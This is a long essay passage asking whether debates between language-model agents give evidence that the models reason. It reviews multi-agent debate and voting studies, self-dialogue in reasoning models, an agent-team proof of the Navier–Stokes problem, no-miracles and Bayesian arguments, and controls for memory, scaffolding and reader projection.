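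The debates did correct some mistakes. In the mixed-team transcripts that the researchers examined, changes from wrong to right answers outnumbered the reverse. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the majorities that were wrong after the first round, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. A vote on the first answers would have left all of those majorities in place, so the later rounds contributed something useful. But nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% in the second round and then stayed flat through the fifth. If the agents were developing arguments together, accuracy would probably have improved more slowly and for longer.

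An agent may also correct itself simply because it gets another try. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this by letting agents revise their answers in isolation, much like the sealed monologues in the Korean debates. On a set of hard academic questions, revising alone worked at least as well as debate for all three models. The most extreme result came from Ministral-3-8B on hard mathematics problems, where it was right 24.7% of the time on its first try, 48.3% after revising alone and 20.7% after debating.

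Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of debate's disadvantage to the space that other agents' messages take up. Suppose an agent has 2,000 tokens for everything it reads and writes, the question takes 200, and each message from another agent takes 300. An agent working alone has 1,800 left for thinking. In a group of three it has 1,200, and in a group of six only 300, which may be too few to finish the calculation.

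They compared debate with voting under 980 combinations of group size and token limit, using five open models and four kinds of reasoning task. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of the combinations, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap was largest under tight token limits and almost disappeared under generous ones, so part of the 93% reflects the tight limits they chose to study. They also cite work by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) in which debate did better when each agent had its own context. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also compared the two methods using open models and matched limits. It found debate slightly better than voting on average, as its losses on some questions nearly cancelled its gains on others.

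Almost all these models are small because the strongest ones already answer such questions nearly perfectly, which leaves debate little to improve. For the models tested, a gain over one agent is poor evidence that agents respond to reasons, since agents that vote without hearing any reasons usually gain as much. But a tie with voting doesn't prove that agents ignore reasons, because good arguments may have helped the debaters about as much as bad arguments and crowded prompts hurt them.

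### Communities that talk their way to the right answer

*Physics of Agents* (2026) provides the best evidence that exchange between agents can add something. El, Paeng and colleagues ran more than 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents each, on competition mathematics problems and political statements. Each mathematics problem had two possible answers. Each agent received the worked solution to a *different* problem, so that the agents had different knowledge to bring to the question.

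The agents first answered without hearing from each other. Over the next eight rounds, each agent sent its neighbours a short message with its answer and one supporting reason, read the messages it received, and answered again. The program labelled some connections as friendly and others as unfriendly. It asked each agent for its answer five times per round and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance.

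On the mathematics problems, the groups became more accurate as they talked. In all four main models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, majorities changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. The initial majority was already based on 32 agents with five answers each, so voting on the first answers can't explain the improvement, and more votes of the same kind would hardly have helped.

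El and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts each agent's next answer from its own leaning and its neighbours' answers. It resembles the magnet formula for agents that follow a majority, but gives friendly and unfriendly neighbours different amounts of influence. One version also allows neighbours who currently have the right answer to have more influence than the others, and the fitted values showed that they did in all four models. A friendly neighbour with the right answer had an estimated 11% to 17% more influence than a friendly neighbour with the wrong answer.

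We would expect this if agents respond to reasons, because it is usually easier to give a good reason for a correct answer than for a wrong one. It also departs from Choi and colleagues' theory, in which right and wrong answers have the same influence. A small advantage for correct answers can add up over eight rounds and many neighbours.

However, the formula uses the agents' answers and ignores the text of their messages, so it can't show that the reasons made the difference. An agent that works on a problem nine times may also improve without help. The formula includes each agent's own leaning, but estimates it from a numerical summary of the question and the agent's background. If the estimate misses part of the model's tendency to find the right answer, the formula may count that part as the neighbours' influence. A better test would send the same answers with the reasons removed or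 swapped, and check whether the right answer still had more influence.

The political statements are a reason for caution too. The agents also moved together on these, and in three of the four models the groups drifted to the right. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello had found drift towards liberal positions, so the direction seems to depend on the set-up. These statements have no correct answer, so the same kind of exchange changed the agents' positions without improving them.

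### One model arguing with itself

Betz, whose agents all ran on GPT-2, remarked that one can also read his simulation as a single agent thinking a topic through. On this reading, whether one agent persuades another matters less than whether a model thinks better in the form of a conversation.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thoughts before they answer, while ordinary models answer more directly. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, then counted four features of conversation in the written thoughts: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them.

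The reasoning models showed far more of these behaviors. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. Kim and colleagues controlled for text length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. In a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own assumption by pointing out that the molecule wasn't benzene, while DeepSeek-V3 went straight to a wrong answer.

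A count like this can't show that the conversation helps, because a model that is good at chemistry might also happen to write conversationally. Kim and colleagues therefore intervened in a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. They used a second network to split the model's internal activity into 32,768 components, each active in certain kinds of text, and chose one that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened or weakened this component while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which it can do with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

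| Surprise component | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

This experiment shows that strengthening the component made the model better at the puzzles, but it is less clear that conversation caused the improvement. With the component strengthened, the model also checked its results almost six more times per puzzle, and a careful person can say "oh, wait" and check a sum without having a conversation.

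Two other results suggest that conversation itself played a smaller part. Strengthening a random conversational component raised accuracy only about four points more than strengthening a random component unrelated to conversation. When the researchers weakened the surprise component, conversational behaviour declined, but accuracy fell by only slightly more than three points. It would probably have fallen further if the model had depended heavily on arguing with itself.

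Kim and colleagues also estimated that a little over a fifth of the improvement came through checking, backtracking and two similar strategies. But they didn't vary the strategies separately, and their method attributes any careful work that the counts miss to the component's direct effect.

They also trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it for correct answers and, to a small extent, for the right format. Its success rate rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its output began to include questions to itself and disagreement, although they hadn't rewarded either. Changes of perspective became more frequent at first, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

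In a further experiment, some models were first trained on solutions written as a dialogue between several characters, and others on solutions to the same problems written as a monologue. After 40 steps of the training that followed, the Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, and the one trained on monologues solved 28%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model trained on neither eventually matched the one trained on dialogues, so in that case dialogue mainly made learning faster.

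The comparison holds the problems and their correct answers constant, which makes it stronger evidence than the counts. But besides having more speakers, a dialogue probably contains more doubts, failed attempts and corrections than a monologue, and a monologue that included these might teach a model just as well.

Researchers disagree about which texts count as conversations. Kim and colleagues found a society of voices in two models, including QwQ-32B, but *DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes QwQ-32B's reasoning as a monologue. Shu and colleagues treat its frequent "Wait..." as a sign of wandering attention, whereas Kim and colleagues count a phrase such as "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives. When Shu and colleagues put ten competition problems into one prompt, QwQ's accuracy fell from 74% to 27%. They then trained models to reason through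 explicit characters in dialogue, and report that this worked better than monologue on the more complex combinations of questions.

Both groups think that dialogue helps, and both have some evidence for it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay about the work on societies of thought, goes further and claims that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. The original study, which two of the three also worked on, suggests more cautiously that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it might be more than a side effect. The experiments support this more cautious claim by showing that small models solve number puzzles better when their reasoning contains more surprise and self-questioning, and that training on dialogues can speed up learning. It is still unclear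 whether this explains why full-sized reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary ones.

Even the cautious version is encouraging for Betz. If raising and answering objections helps a model find correct answers, a good argument between copies of one model may use the same ability, and it matters less that the participants aren't really separate. But GPT-2 had no training of this kind, so we can't tell from these results whether its posts helped it think about drugs.

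### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Large teams of agents now solve problems far harder than any of these tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. The agents proved that it can by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

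According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents worked in groups and could message others in their group, run code and read a saved copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. The group that succeeded had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

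A checked proof is much better evidence than a good transcript, because style, confidence and the number of agents that agree don't affect whether it passes the check. The agents also can't have copied the proof from a published solution, since none existed. (OpenAI says it can't rule out that anonymised data from two mathematicians working on related problems helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely and notes that the proofs differ significantly.) So the system as a whole can do original mathematics of the highest difficulty.

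It is harder to say how much the agents' conversation contributed. A large team can succeed without talking, because one correct proof is enough and a checker can reject the failed attempts. If each agent working alone had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the proof, and their attempts were independent, 10,000 agents would have about an 86% chance of finding it at least once.

The real agents did share their work, though, partly through people. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff gave this solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The staff later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them on to others, including the group that found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes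 the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Information from other agents probably helped, since the successful group built on earlier results. But OpenAI doesn't report a run in which the same number of agents worked without messages, and such a run would be expensive. Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. It would be cheaper to make the comparison on the related problem that 100 agents solved in two days.

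The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or roughly one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so most of the text was probably calculation and private reasoning. We also don't know how many of the messages were arguments. A message like "This approach fails when the viscosity is small" is very useful to a colleague even when there is no disagreement to resolve.

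## Could a good debate come about without reasoning?

A program can check a proof about fluids, but not a debate about drug laws. To get from such a debate to an ability of the model, one has to argue that nothing else is likely to have produced it. Betz did this in a single sentence, the one about the miracle. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Agents running on GPT-2 held a self-sustaining, sensible debate and adjusted their opinions reasonably.
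2. If GPT-2 can process and respond to reasons, such a debate is no surprise.
3. If GPT-2 can't, such a debate would be close to a miracle.
4. So GPT-2 can probably process and respond to reasons.

The first premise is doubtful for the 2021 simulation, where the scaffold or a few echoed words may have changed the opinions. The premise might hold for a newer model, but the argument would still need the third premise. "Reasoning" here can mean only that the model works out, at least roughly, whether one claim supports or undermines another, even for claims it hasn't encountered before.

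### A miracle in the philosophy of science

Betz's argument closely resembles a well-known argument for scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that on any other view, science's success would be a miracle. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, restates this in terms of probability: an approximately true theory will very probably succeed, any other theory will very probably fail, and our best theories have succeeded, so they are probably approximately true.

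Colin Howson objected in 2000 that this ignores the base rate, meaning how common true theories are. Dyck illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right for 95% of the people who have a disease and 95% of those who don't. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, 100 people in a town of 100,000 have it, and 95 of them test positive. But 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people test positive too, so fewer than 2% of those who test positive have the disease. In the same way, if only one theory in 1,000 is approximately true and 5% of the others succeed anyway, a successful theory is probably false.

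Some realists reply that scientists don't pick theories at random. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) makes the related point that the no-miracles argument only ever concerned well-established theories. Dyck answers the first reply by pointing out that we would then need the base rate for the theories scientists do pick, which nobody knows either. Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, think neglected base rates explain why realists and their opponents keep talking past one another.

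One can also treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, without probabilities. Dyck thinks this may avoid Howson's objection, but would convince fewer people and give realists a weaker answer to the "pessimistic induction", the observation that many successful past theories turned out to be false. Language models have a similar history, in which BERT's 77% on the warrant test looked like comprehension until Niven and Kao removed the cues.

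### What a good debate is worth

Let $R$ be the claim that the model reasons in the modest sense and $D$ the observation that it produced a good debate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is then

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(\neg R \mid D)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)} \times \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid \neg R)}$$

The left side is the odds, after seeing the debate, that the model reasons, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it. The last fraction is the probability of a good debate if the model reasons, divided by the probability if it doesn't. If the two probabilities are equal, this fraction is 1 and we learn nothing about $R$ from the debate, however good it was.

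All the numbers in the next table are invented. The last three columns show the updated probability that the model reasons, given a good debate, for someone who started at 1%, 10% or 50%.

| Chance of a good debate with reasoning | Chance without reasoning | Started at 1% | Started at 10% | Started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 45% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 40% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

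Only in the top row would a good debate without reasoning be close to a miracle, and even there a firm sceptic ends up slightly below even odds. GPT-2 deserved a fairly low starting probability because it had scored close to chance at choosing the right warrant for an argument. In the middle row, a good debate is twice as likely with reasoning as without, so it is evidence of reasoning, but someone who started at 10% should still think the model probably doesn't reason.

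By the same rule, a bad debate is evidence against reasoning. In the middle row, a bad debate has a 20% chance if the model reasons and a 60% chance if it doesn't, so it should lower a starting probability of 10% that the model reasons to about 4%. It is inconsistent to count good debates in a model's favour and treat bad ones as irrelevant.

Dyck credits Dawid and Hartmann with a way to do without the base rate. Suppose that 30% of all simulated debates turn out well, and that 10% of debates between systems without reasoning would. Then at most a third of the good debates can have come from systems without reasoning, whatever the base rate is. But this calculation requires the success rate among *all* the debates researchers try, including unpublished failures. Betz chose how often agents write, and how GPT-2 picks its words, after preliminary studies. This was sensible, but it means that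 the 1,800 runs come from a set-up he had already selected for producing decent conversations.

Someone who studies debates has an advantage over the scientific realist, because they can build a program that doesn't reason and see how good its debates are. How might such a program do well?

### Debates the model has read

A model may be reproducing what people have said. GPT-2 could have done this without repeating a whole debate, because stock arguments about drugs fit together in many orders, and so do the standard moves of a debate. People often answer an objection with "that's a fair point, but" and then offer a compromise. A program that had learned these patterns could write the exchange about Mill Lane without working out where the cars would go.

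Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the more careful sceptics as saying that models interpolate, meaning that they handle cases that resemble their training examples and become unreliable further away. A new topic is therefore the obvious test, but *Deflating Deflationism* points out that nobody has a good theory of how much novelty is enough, and that changing the names in a familiar puzzle hardly makes it new. When Jang and colleagues gave the Korean reactors a fictional name, for example, they made it harder for a model to recall the real panel's decision, but the usual arguments about nuclear power still applied.

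A better topic would be one nobody has argued about before, such as whether an invented village whose well fills only on odd-numbered days should hold its market on the 4th or on the 5th, when the ferry doesn't run. A model could still write that either date would help some people and inconvenience others, which is true of nearly every proposal. Readers should therefore count only arguments that depend on the invented facts, such as the point that visitors can't reach a market on the 5th.

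If a model did badly here, that would be evidence for the memory explanation, though not proof. *Deflating Deflationism* discusses an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. This suggests pure recall, but people make similar mistakes. Many readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Both people and models may sometimes give a familiar answer without thinking and at other times reason.

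### One writer for all the parts

Another way to make recall less useful is to give each agent information that the others lack. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared three ways of simulating a conversation between two characters with private goals and secrets. In "script" mode, one model was given both characters' information and wrote the whole conversation at once. In "agents" mode, each character had its own agent, which was given only that character's information. "Mindreaders" mode also used two agents, but each was given the other character's goals and secrets as well.

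The researchers ran 450 conversations per mode with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4 then rated how well the characters reached their goals. Scripts and mindreaders scored significantly higher than agents that had to find things out. Human readers also found the scripts more natural than the conversations between separate agents, which tended to be wordy and repetitive.

Two of the tasks show why. In one, strangers at a party each have a list of friends and want to know whether they have one in common. The shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in scripts and 39% of the way through with separate agents. In one script, a guest makes small talk and then asks whether the other knows Jacob, the friend they share, which reads smoothly even though no real guest could have known which name to try.

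In the other task, a buyer and a seller bargained over goods. Scripts ended in a deal 94% of the time, while conversations between separate agents did so 30% of the time. The scripts' rate is suspiciously high. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the separate agents negotiated badly, since they tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely, as a sensible buyer might.

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 scripted conversations and let it play the separate agents. It sounded as natural as the scripts and closed 93% of the deals, but it had hardly improved at finding shared friends. In one conversation, it asked about a Chris and then about a Demetrius. It had learned to name somebody early, but it lacked the knowledge that made this work in the scripts. So a model can learn how a successful conversation sounds without learning the skill that such a conversation normally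 takes.

Both models are old, and current ones may do much better. But it is still hard to tell which mode a simulation uses. Zhou and colleagues had to search the code of a well-known simulation by Park and colleagues to find out, and they recommend that every simulation come with a card stating what each agent can see.

Most simulated debates fall between a script and a real meeting. The agents run separately, but they usually share the topic and the full transcript, and each can guess what the other will argue. A debate would be more informative if one agent had the accident figures for a main street and the other had the delivery times for its shops. Each would then have to ask the other a useful question and use the answer. El and colleagues came close to this by giving each agent a different worked solution.

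Writing a script may still take reasoning, though. A novelist who writes both sides of a good argument has usually thought about both. Scripts are misleading about whether a model can discover what somebody else knows, but Betz was talking about a slightly different ability.

### What the program around the model can do

The scaffold could also produce some of what looks like reasoning. Betz describes his agents as language models with "additional cognitive architecture", in particular a "minimalist belief system". This system is the list of up to eight posts, and ordinary code controls which posts are added and removed.

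On some philosophical views, the whole arrangement has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. One is Jerry Fodor's theory that thinking takes place in an inner language. For a language agent, the paper says, that language is English. The paper allows that a stricter theory might exclude such agents by requiring the inner workings of a human mind.

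Even if Betz's agents had beliefs of this kind, that wouldn't mean they revised them for reasons. Agent 8 would have lost some of its beliefs only because the program deleted posts.

Fixed code can keep the speakers in order and remind them of the topic, but it can't write the objection about Mill Lane unless a programmer put it there. To measure how much the code contributes, one can keep it and replace the model, for instance with a program that picks a random post from Kialo whenever an agent has to write something. If readers found those debates nearly as sensible as GPT-2's, GPT-2 would deserve little credit. Betz's listening agents, which only passed posts around, come close to this control condition, and their opinions still clustered and split. But nobody seems to have asked readers to compare the two kinds of conversation.

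### ELIZA meets PARRY

Two programs made entirely of such fixed rules held a conversation on 18 September 1972, long before language models. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, running a set of rules called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the other person's words into questions. Kenneth Colby's PARRY imitated a patient with paranoia. Researchers connected the two by computer network, and *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) reproduces the conversation with some joking comments.

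The conversation has something like a plot. PARRY brought up horse races, crooked gambling and a bookie who hadn't paid. Its replies then became irritable, including "You keep asking me the same things, why not change the topic?" The complaint was fair, because DOCTOR had already printed "I am not sure I understand you fully" four times. Later PARRY accused DOCTOR of having "a one-track mind". When DOCTOR asked why, PARRY answered, "I used to go to the track every week." The conversation ended with a goodbye from PARRY and a request for $399.29 from DOCTOR.

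A rule that reacts to the word "track" would produce PARRY's funny line about the track without PARRY intending a pun. Readers would notice the double meaning themselves, and the commentator had prepared them for it with "you ready for this?" The programs' weaknesses are also easy to see. PARRY printed "I went to the races" six times, and DOCTOR swapped pronouns to produce "Do you wish that you did get I?"

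By a generous standard, this conversation kept going without outside help, had a topic and included a change of attitude for an understandable reason. It shows that readers can supply much of the meaning, but not that they supply all of it in a debate between modern models, which usually stays coherent for more than a page.

Even so, Betz's reading of agent 8 contains a possible example. One of the six posts that Betz counted as plainly in favour of legalising drugs doesn't mention drugs. It asks why someone shouldn't be allowed to pick up a few cakes at the supermarket. A person in this debate might well offer cakes as an analogy, and the other posts make it natural to read the sentence that way. But Betz had to complete the argument himself, and he was trying to find out whether GPT-2 had connected the cakes with drug laws.

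One could measure how much the reader contributes to the appearance of an answer by showing people a turn from a debate with two replies, the real one and one from the same stage of another debate on the same topic. If they can't tell which reply belongs there, the appearance comes mostly from the reader. Many of DOCTOR's replies, such as "Please go on", would fit almost anywhere, whereas a reply about slowing the traffic on Mill Lane fits only after somebody has mentioned Mill Lane.

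Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also warn against mistaking plausible talk for thought. They describe a simulated town meeting in which agents representing renters, planners and rural residents all come to support one flood-insurance plan. The agents mention "equity" and "resilience" but leave out concerns such as people losing their homes. Li, Wu and colleagues call this an illusion of consensus, because no agent went through the deliberation needed to support it.

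They offer the meeting as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. They also consider the objection that people, too, often invent their reasons afterwards. They answer that people's justifications still depend on memories, values and ideas about cause and effect, whereas a model's may depend on none of these. That is the point in dispute, but they propose a good test, which is to change an assumption in the middle of a conversation and check whether the views that depended on it change too. If the agents learn that Mill Lane has been closed to cars for years, they should drop the worry about the school gate and keep the worry about the shops.

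These explanations can also work together. The model may recall the sentences from memory, the scaffold may arrange them, and the reader may connect them. A control that rules out only one explanation may therefore do little to reduce the chance of a good debate without reasoning.

### Does a second machine add anything?

Philosophers have asked for decades what a conversation can show about a machine, though they usually had in mind a conversation with a person. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Deflating Deflationism* takes the lesson of Turing's proposal to be that we shouldn't assume a machine can't think merely because it is a machine. According to Millière and Buckner, language models now reliably pass short,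 controlled versions of the test.

On Turing's approach, a debate between machines is a weaker test than a conversation with a person in one way, because the interrogator is meant to ask awkward questions and another model may be too agreeable to ask them. It is a stronger test in that no human takes part who could supply the content, as ELIZA's users did for most of their conversations. Researchers can also repeat the debate thousands of times and vary one thing at a time.

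Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they look for increasingly demanding kinds of evidence rather than one decisive test. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, the next is expert problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and the Navier–Stokes proof has since provided a candidate for the third. On this view, a good debate between models is fairly elementary evidence of intelligence, and there is now stronger evidence.

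Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them doesn't amount to general intelligence. A debate on many unfamiliar topics would meet this objection better than a single test score, but a discussion of one topic among twenty agents would not.

Ned Block raised a more fundamental objection to tests of behaviour in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. Such a machine, he argued, would converse as well as a person but have no intelligence. Two of these machines could also hold an excellent debate, so his objection applies to debates between machines too.

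Nobody could build Block's machine. If there were 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, it would have to store $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Millière and Buckner add that language models have been shown to write text that isn't in their training data, and can memorise only a limited amount. So a language model isn't a look-up table, and must be using something more general. But Block's argument still shows that behaviour alone can't settle whether a machine reasons, because that also depends on how it arrives at its replies.

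Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, and the training text contains only the words. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually takes one person's place. It can make small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

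If another octopus replaces the second islander, nobody on the cable means anything any longer. So on Bender and Koller's view, a debate between machines shows less than a conversation with a person, if it shows anything. But even if they are right, Betz's claim may be partly true. One can follow some relations between reasons without knowing what the words refer to. For example, if all zorps are blick and this is a zorp, then it is blick, whatever a zorp is. A system could be good at such inferences and still understand nothing in Bender and Koller's sense. Knowing that an overdose is a reason against legalising drugs takes more than such inferences, and here Bender and Koller would say that the human reader supplies the understanding.

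Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot is best described as playing a role. In one of their examples, a model is asked to think of an object and answer questions about it. The model plays a character who has an object in mind, but it needn't have chosen one itself. If the model generates its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well.

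The idea of role play seems particularly apt for simulated debates, where one model usually plays both sides. The model can't both want the street closed and want it open, so its agents' convictions belong to the characters. Role play also fits the Korean experiment, in which agents nearly stopped changing their minds when a single line stated their side. On this view, a second machine adds something because it makes the role play obvious. But playing a good debater still requires good arguments, and the model has to write its own, unlike an actor with a script. The idea of role play therefore counts against saying that the model itself has changed its mind, but much less against saying that it can handle reasons.

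### Those who credit models with minds

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) give the boldest recent defence of the thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in the more cautious *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when somebody asks it for the capital of France. They argue that if it understands and answers questions, it must also have the beliefs, aims and other states that go with doing so.

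They accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first is to conclude that a model is *just* a word predictor because it predicts words. A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just pigment in oil. The second is to treat poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

Cappelen and Dever think a debate between machines adds little, because ordinary question and answer is already enough evidence of a capacity. Their second point also conflicts with Betz's argument, because if a bad debate were no evidence at all against a capacity, then by Bayes' rule a good one would be no evidence for it. They are right that a single failure proves little and that people fail in strange ways too. But a model that regularly ignored its opponent's objections would give some reason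 to doubt that it understood them.

*Deflating Deflationism*, by Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street, defends a more modest position. People naturally explain a chatbot's behaviour by what it knows or wants, and the paper accepts these explanations as a starting point that evidence can overturn. It limits this to states such as knowledge, belief and desire, which don't seem to require consciousness. On this view, a coherent debate would give some further reason to describe the agents in these terms, and the tests with hidden turns or changed reasons could provide evidence that overturns the description.

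*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the claim that models think like humans and the claim that they understand nothing. It argues that they have substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, and recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably do. Debating is one task to ask about, and the answer may well differ between a debate about drug laws and one about an invented village.

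*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends learning from research on animal minds. A famous warning from that field is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements of the people questioning him. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Letting models debate one another is a similar control, because it removes the person who might be giving hints. The hints in the prompts remain and have to be removed separately.

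### But we know people's minds from behaviour too

A defender of Betz can reply that we never observe anyone's reasoning directly. We credit other people with reasoning because of what they say and do, and it seems unfair to ask more of a machine. *Deflating Deflationism* cites Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. We would be sure the pen-pal had a mind even if we had never met, so why should it matter if the pen-pal turned out to be a machine?

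A good debate is stronger evidence of reasoning in people than in language models, because we know more about how people came by their abilities. I know that I reason, at least sometimes, and other people have similar brains and a similar upbringing. They also can't have read trillions of words of other people's arguments. When a ten-year-old makes a good point about traffic on Mill Lane, she may have heard it from her parents, but she can't have picked it out of a million similar discussions. Bayes' rule can therefore lead to different conclusions about people and models. The prior probability that a person reasons is high, and a person would be very unlikely to debate well without reasoning. A language model is more likely to do so, because it has learned from so much human argument.

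According to this defence, we do have less evidence to go on with a chatbot, but it is questionable how much its training explains. The test is whether explaining its behaviour by training competes with explaining it by mental abilities. The two explanations plausibly compete for reports of feelings, because a model trained on people's descriptions of pain would write such descriptions whether or not it felt any.

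A language model may be both predicting words and reasoning when it debates. Someone who completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has solved a small problem in logic. The text used to train a model to predict the next word contains many such problems, and learning to reason is one way for the model to get better at them. Saying that the model "only predicts words" therefore doesn't explain how it predicts them. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a system's training goal that it can do nothing else.

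I think this reply is right but limited. A model's training doesn't rule out reasoning, but it is another possible source of good debates, so a good debate without reasoning need not be a miracle. To rule out that source, we need to either use topics on which memory is of little help or examine how the model produces its turns.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can record and alter a model's internal activity while it writes, as Kim and colleagues did with the component for surprise. Millière and Buckner explain that altering is better than recording because a program may be able to read information from a model's activity even if the model doesn't use it. If researchers erase the information and the model gets worse at the task, the model must have been using it.

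For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should predict "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activity, it became worse at choosing the right verb. This is good evidence that the model keeps track of number and doesn't merely recall common phrases.

A similar test might work for debates. Researchers could look for activity in the model that represents whether a reason supports closing the street or keeping it open, then reverse that activity without changing the words. If the model reasons, its next turn and its private stance should change accordingly. If it only recognises familiar phrases about traffic, the reversal should have little effect. Researchers would then have to check whether the same activity plays the same role in the debate about the village market, because a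 separate mechanism for each familiar topic would be closer to memory than to reasoning.

This could help to decide between reasoning and memory, but the scaffold and the reader are outside the model, so testing their contributions requires the other controls. Researchers would also have to agree on what reasoning looks like inside a model, and there may be no sharp boundary between clever interpolation and bad reasoning. Cappelen and Dever deny that this kind of research can reveal a model's mental states. Their objection matters less for Betz, whose conclusion only requires that the model respond sensibly to reasons.

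Controlling a model's training text would test the memory explanation more directly. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with models trained only on sentences in which the subject and verb stood next to each other. The models still got the agreement right when many words came between the two, so they had learned more than the examples they had seen. One could likewise remove every argument about drugs from a model's training text, leave in plain facts about drugs and arguments about other topics, and then run Betz's simulation on the trained model. If it still produced sensible posts about legalisation, they would be much harder to explain by memory. GPT-2, the model that Betz's conclusion was about, is small enough to train cheaply by current standards.
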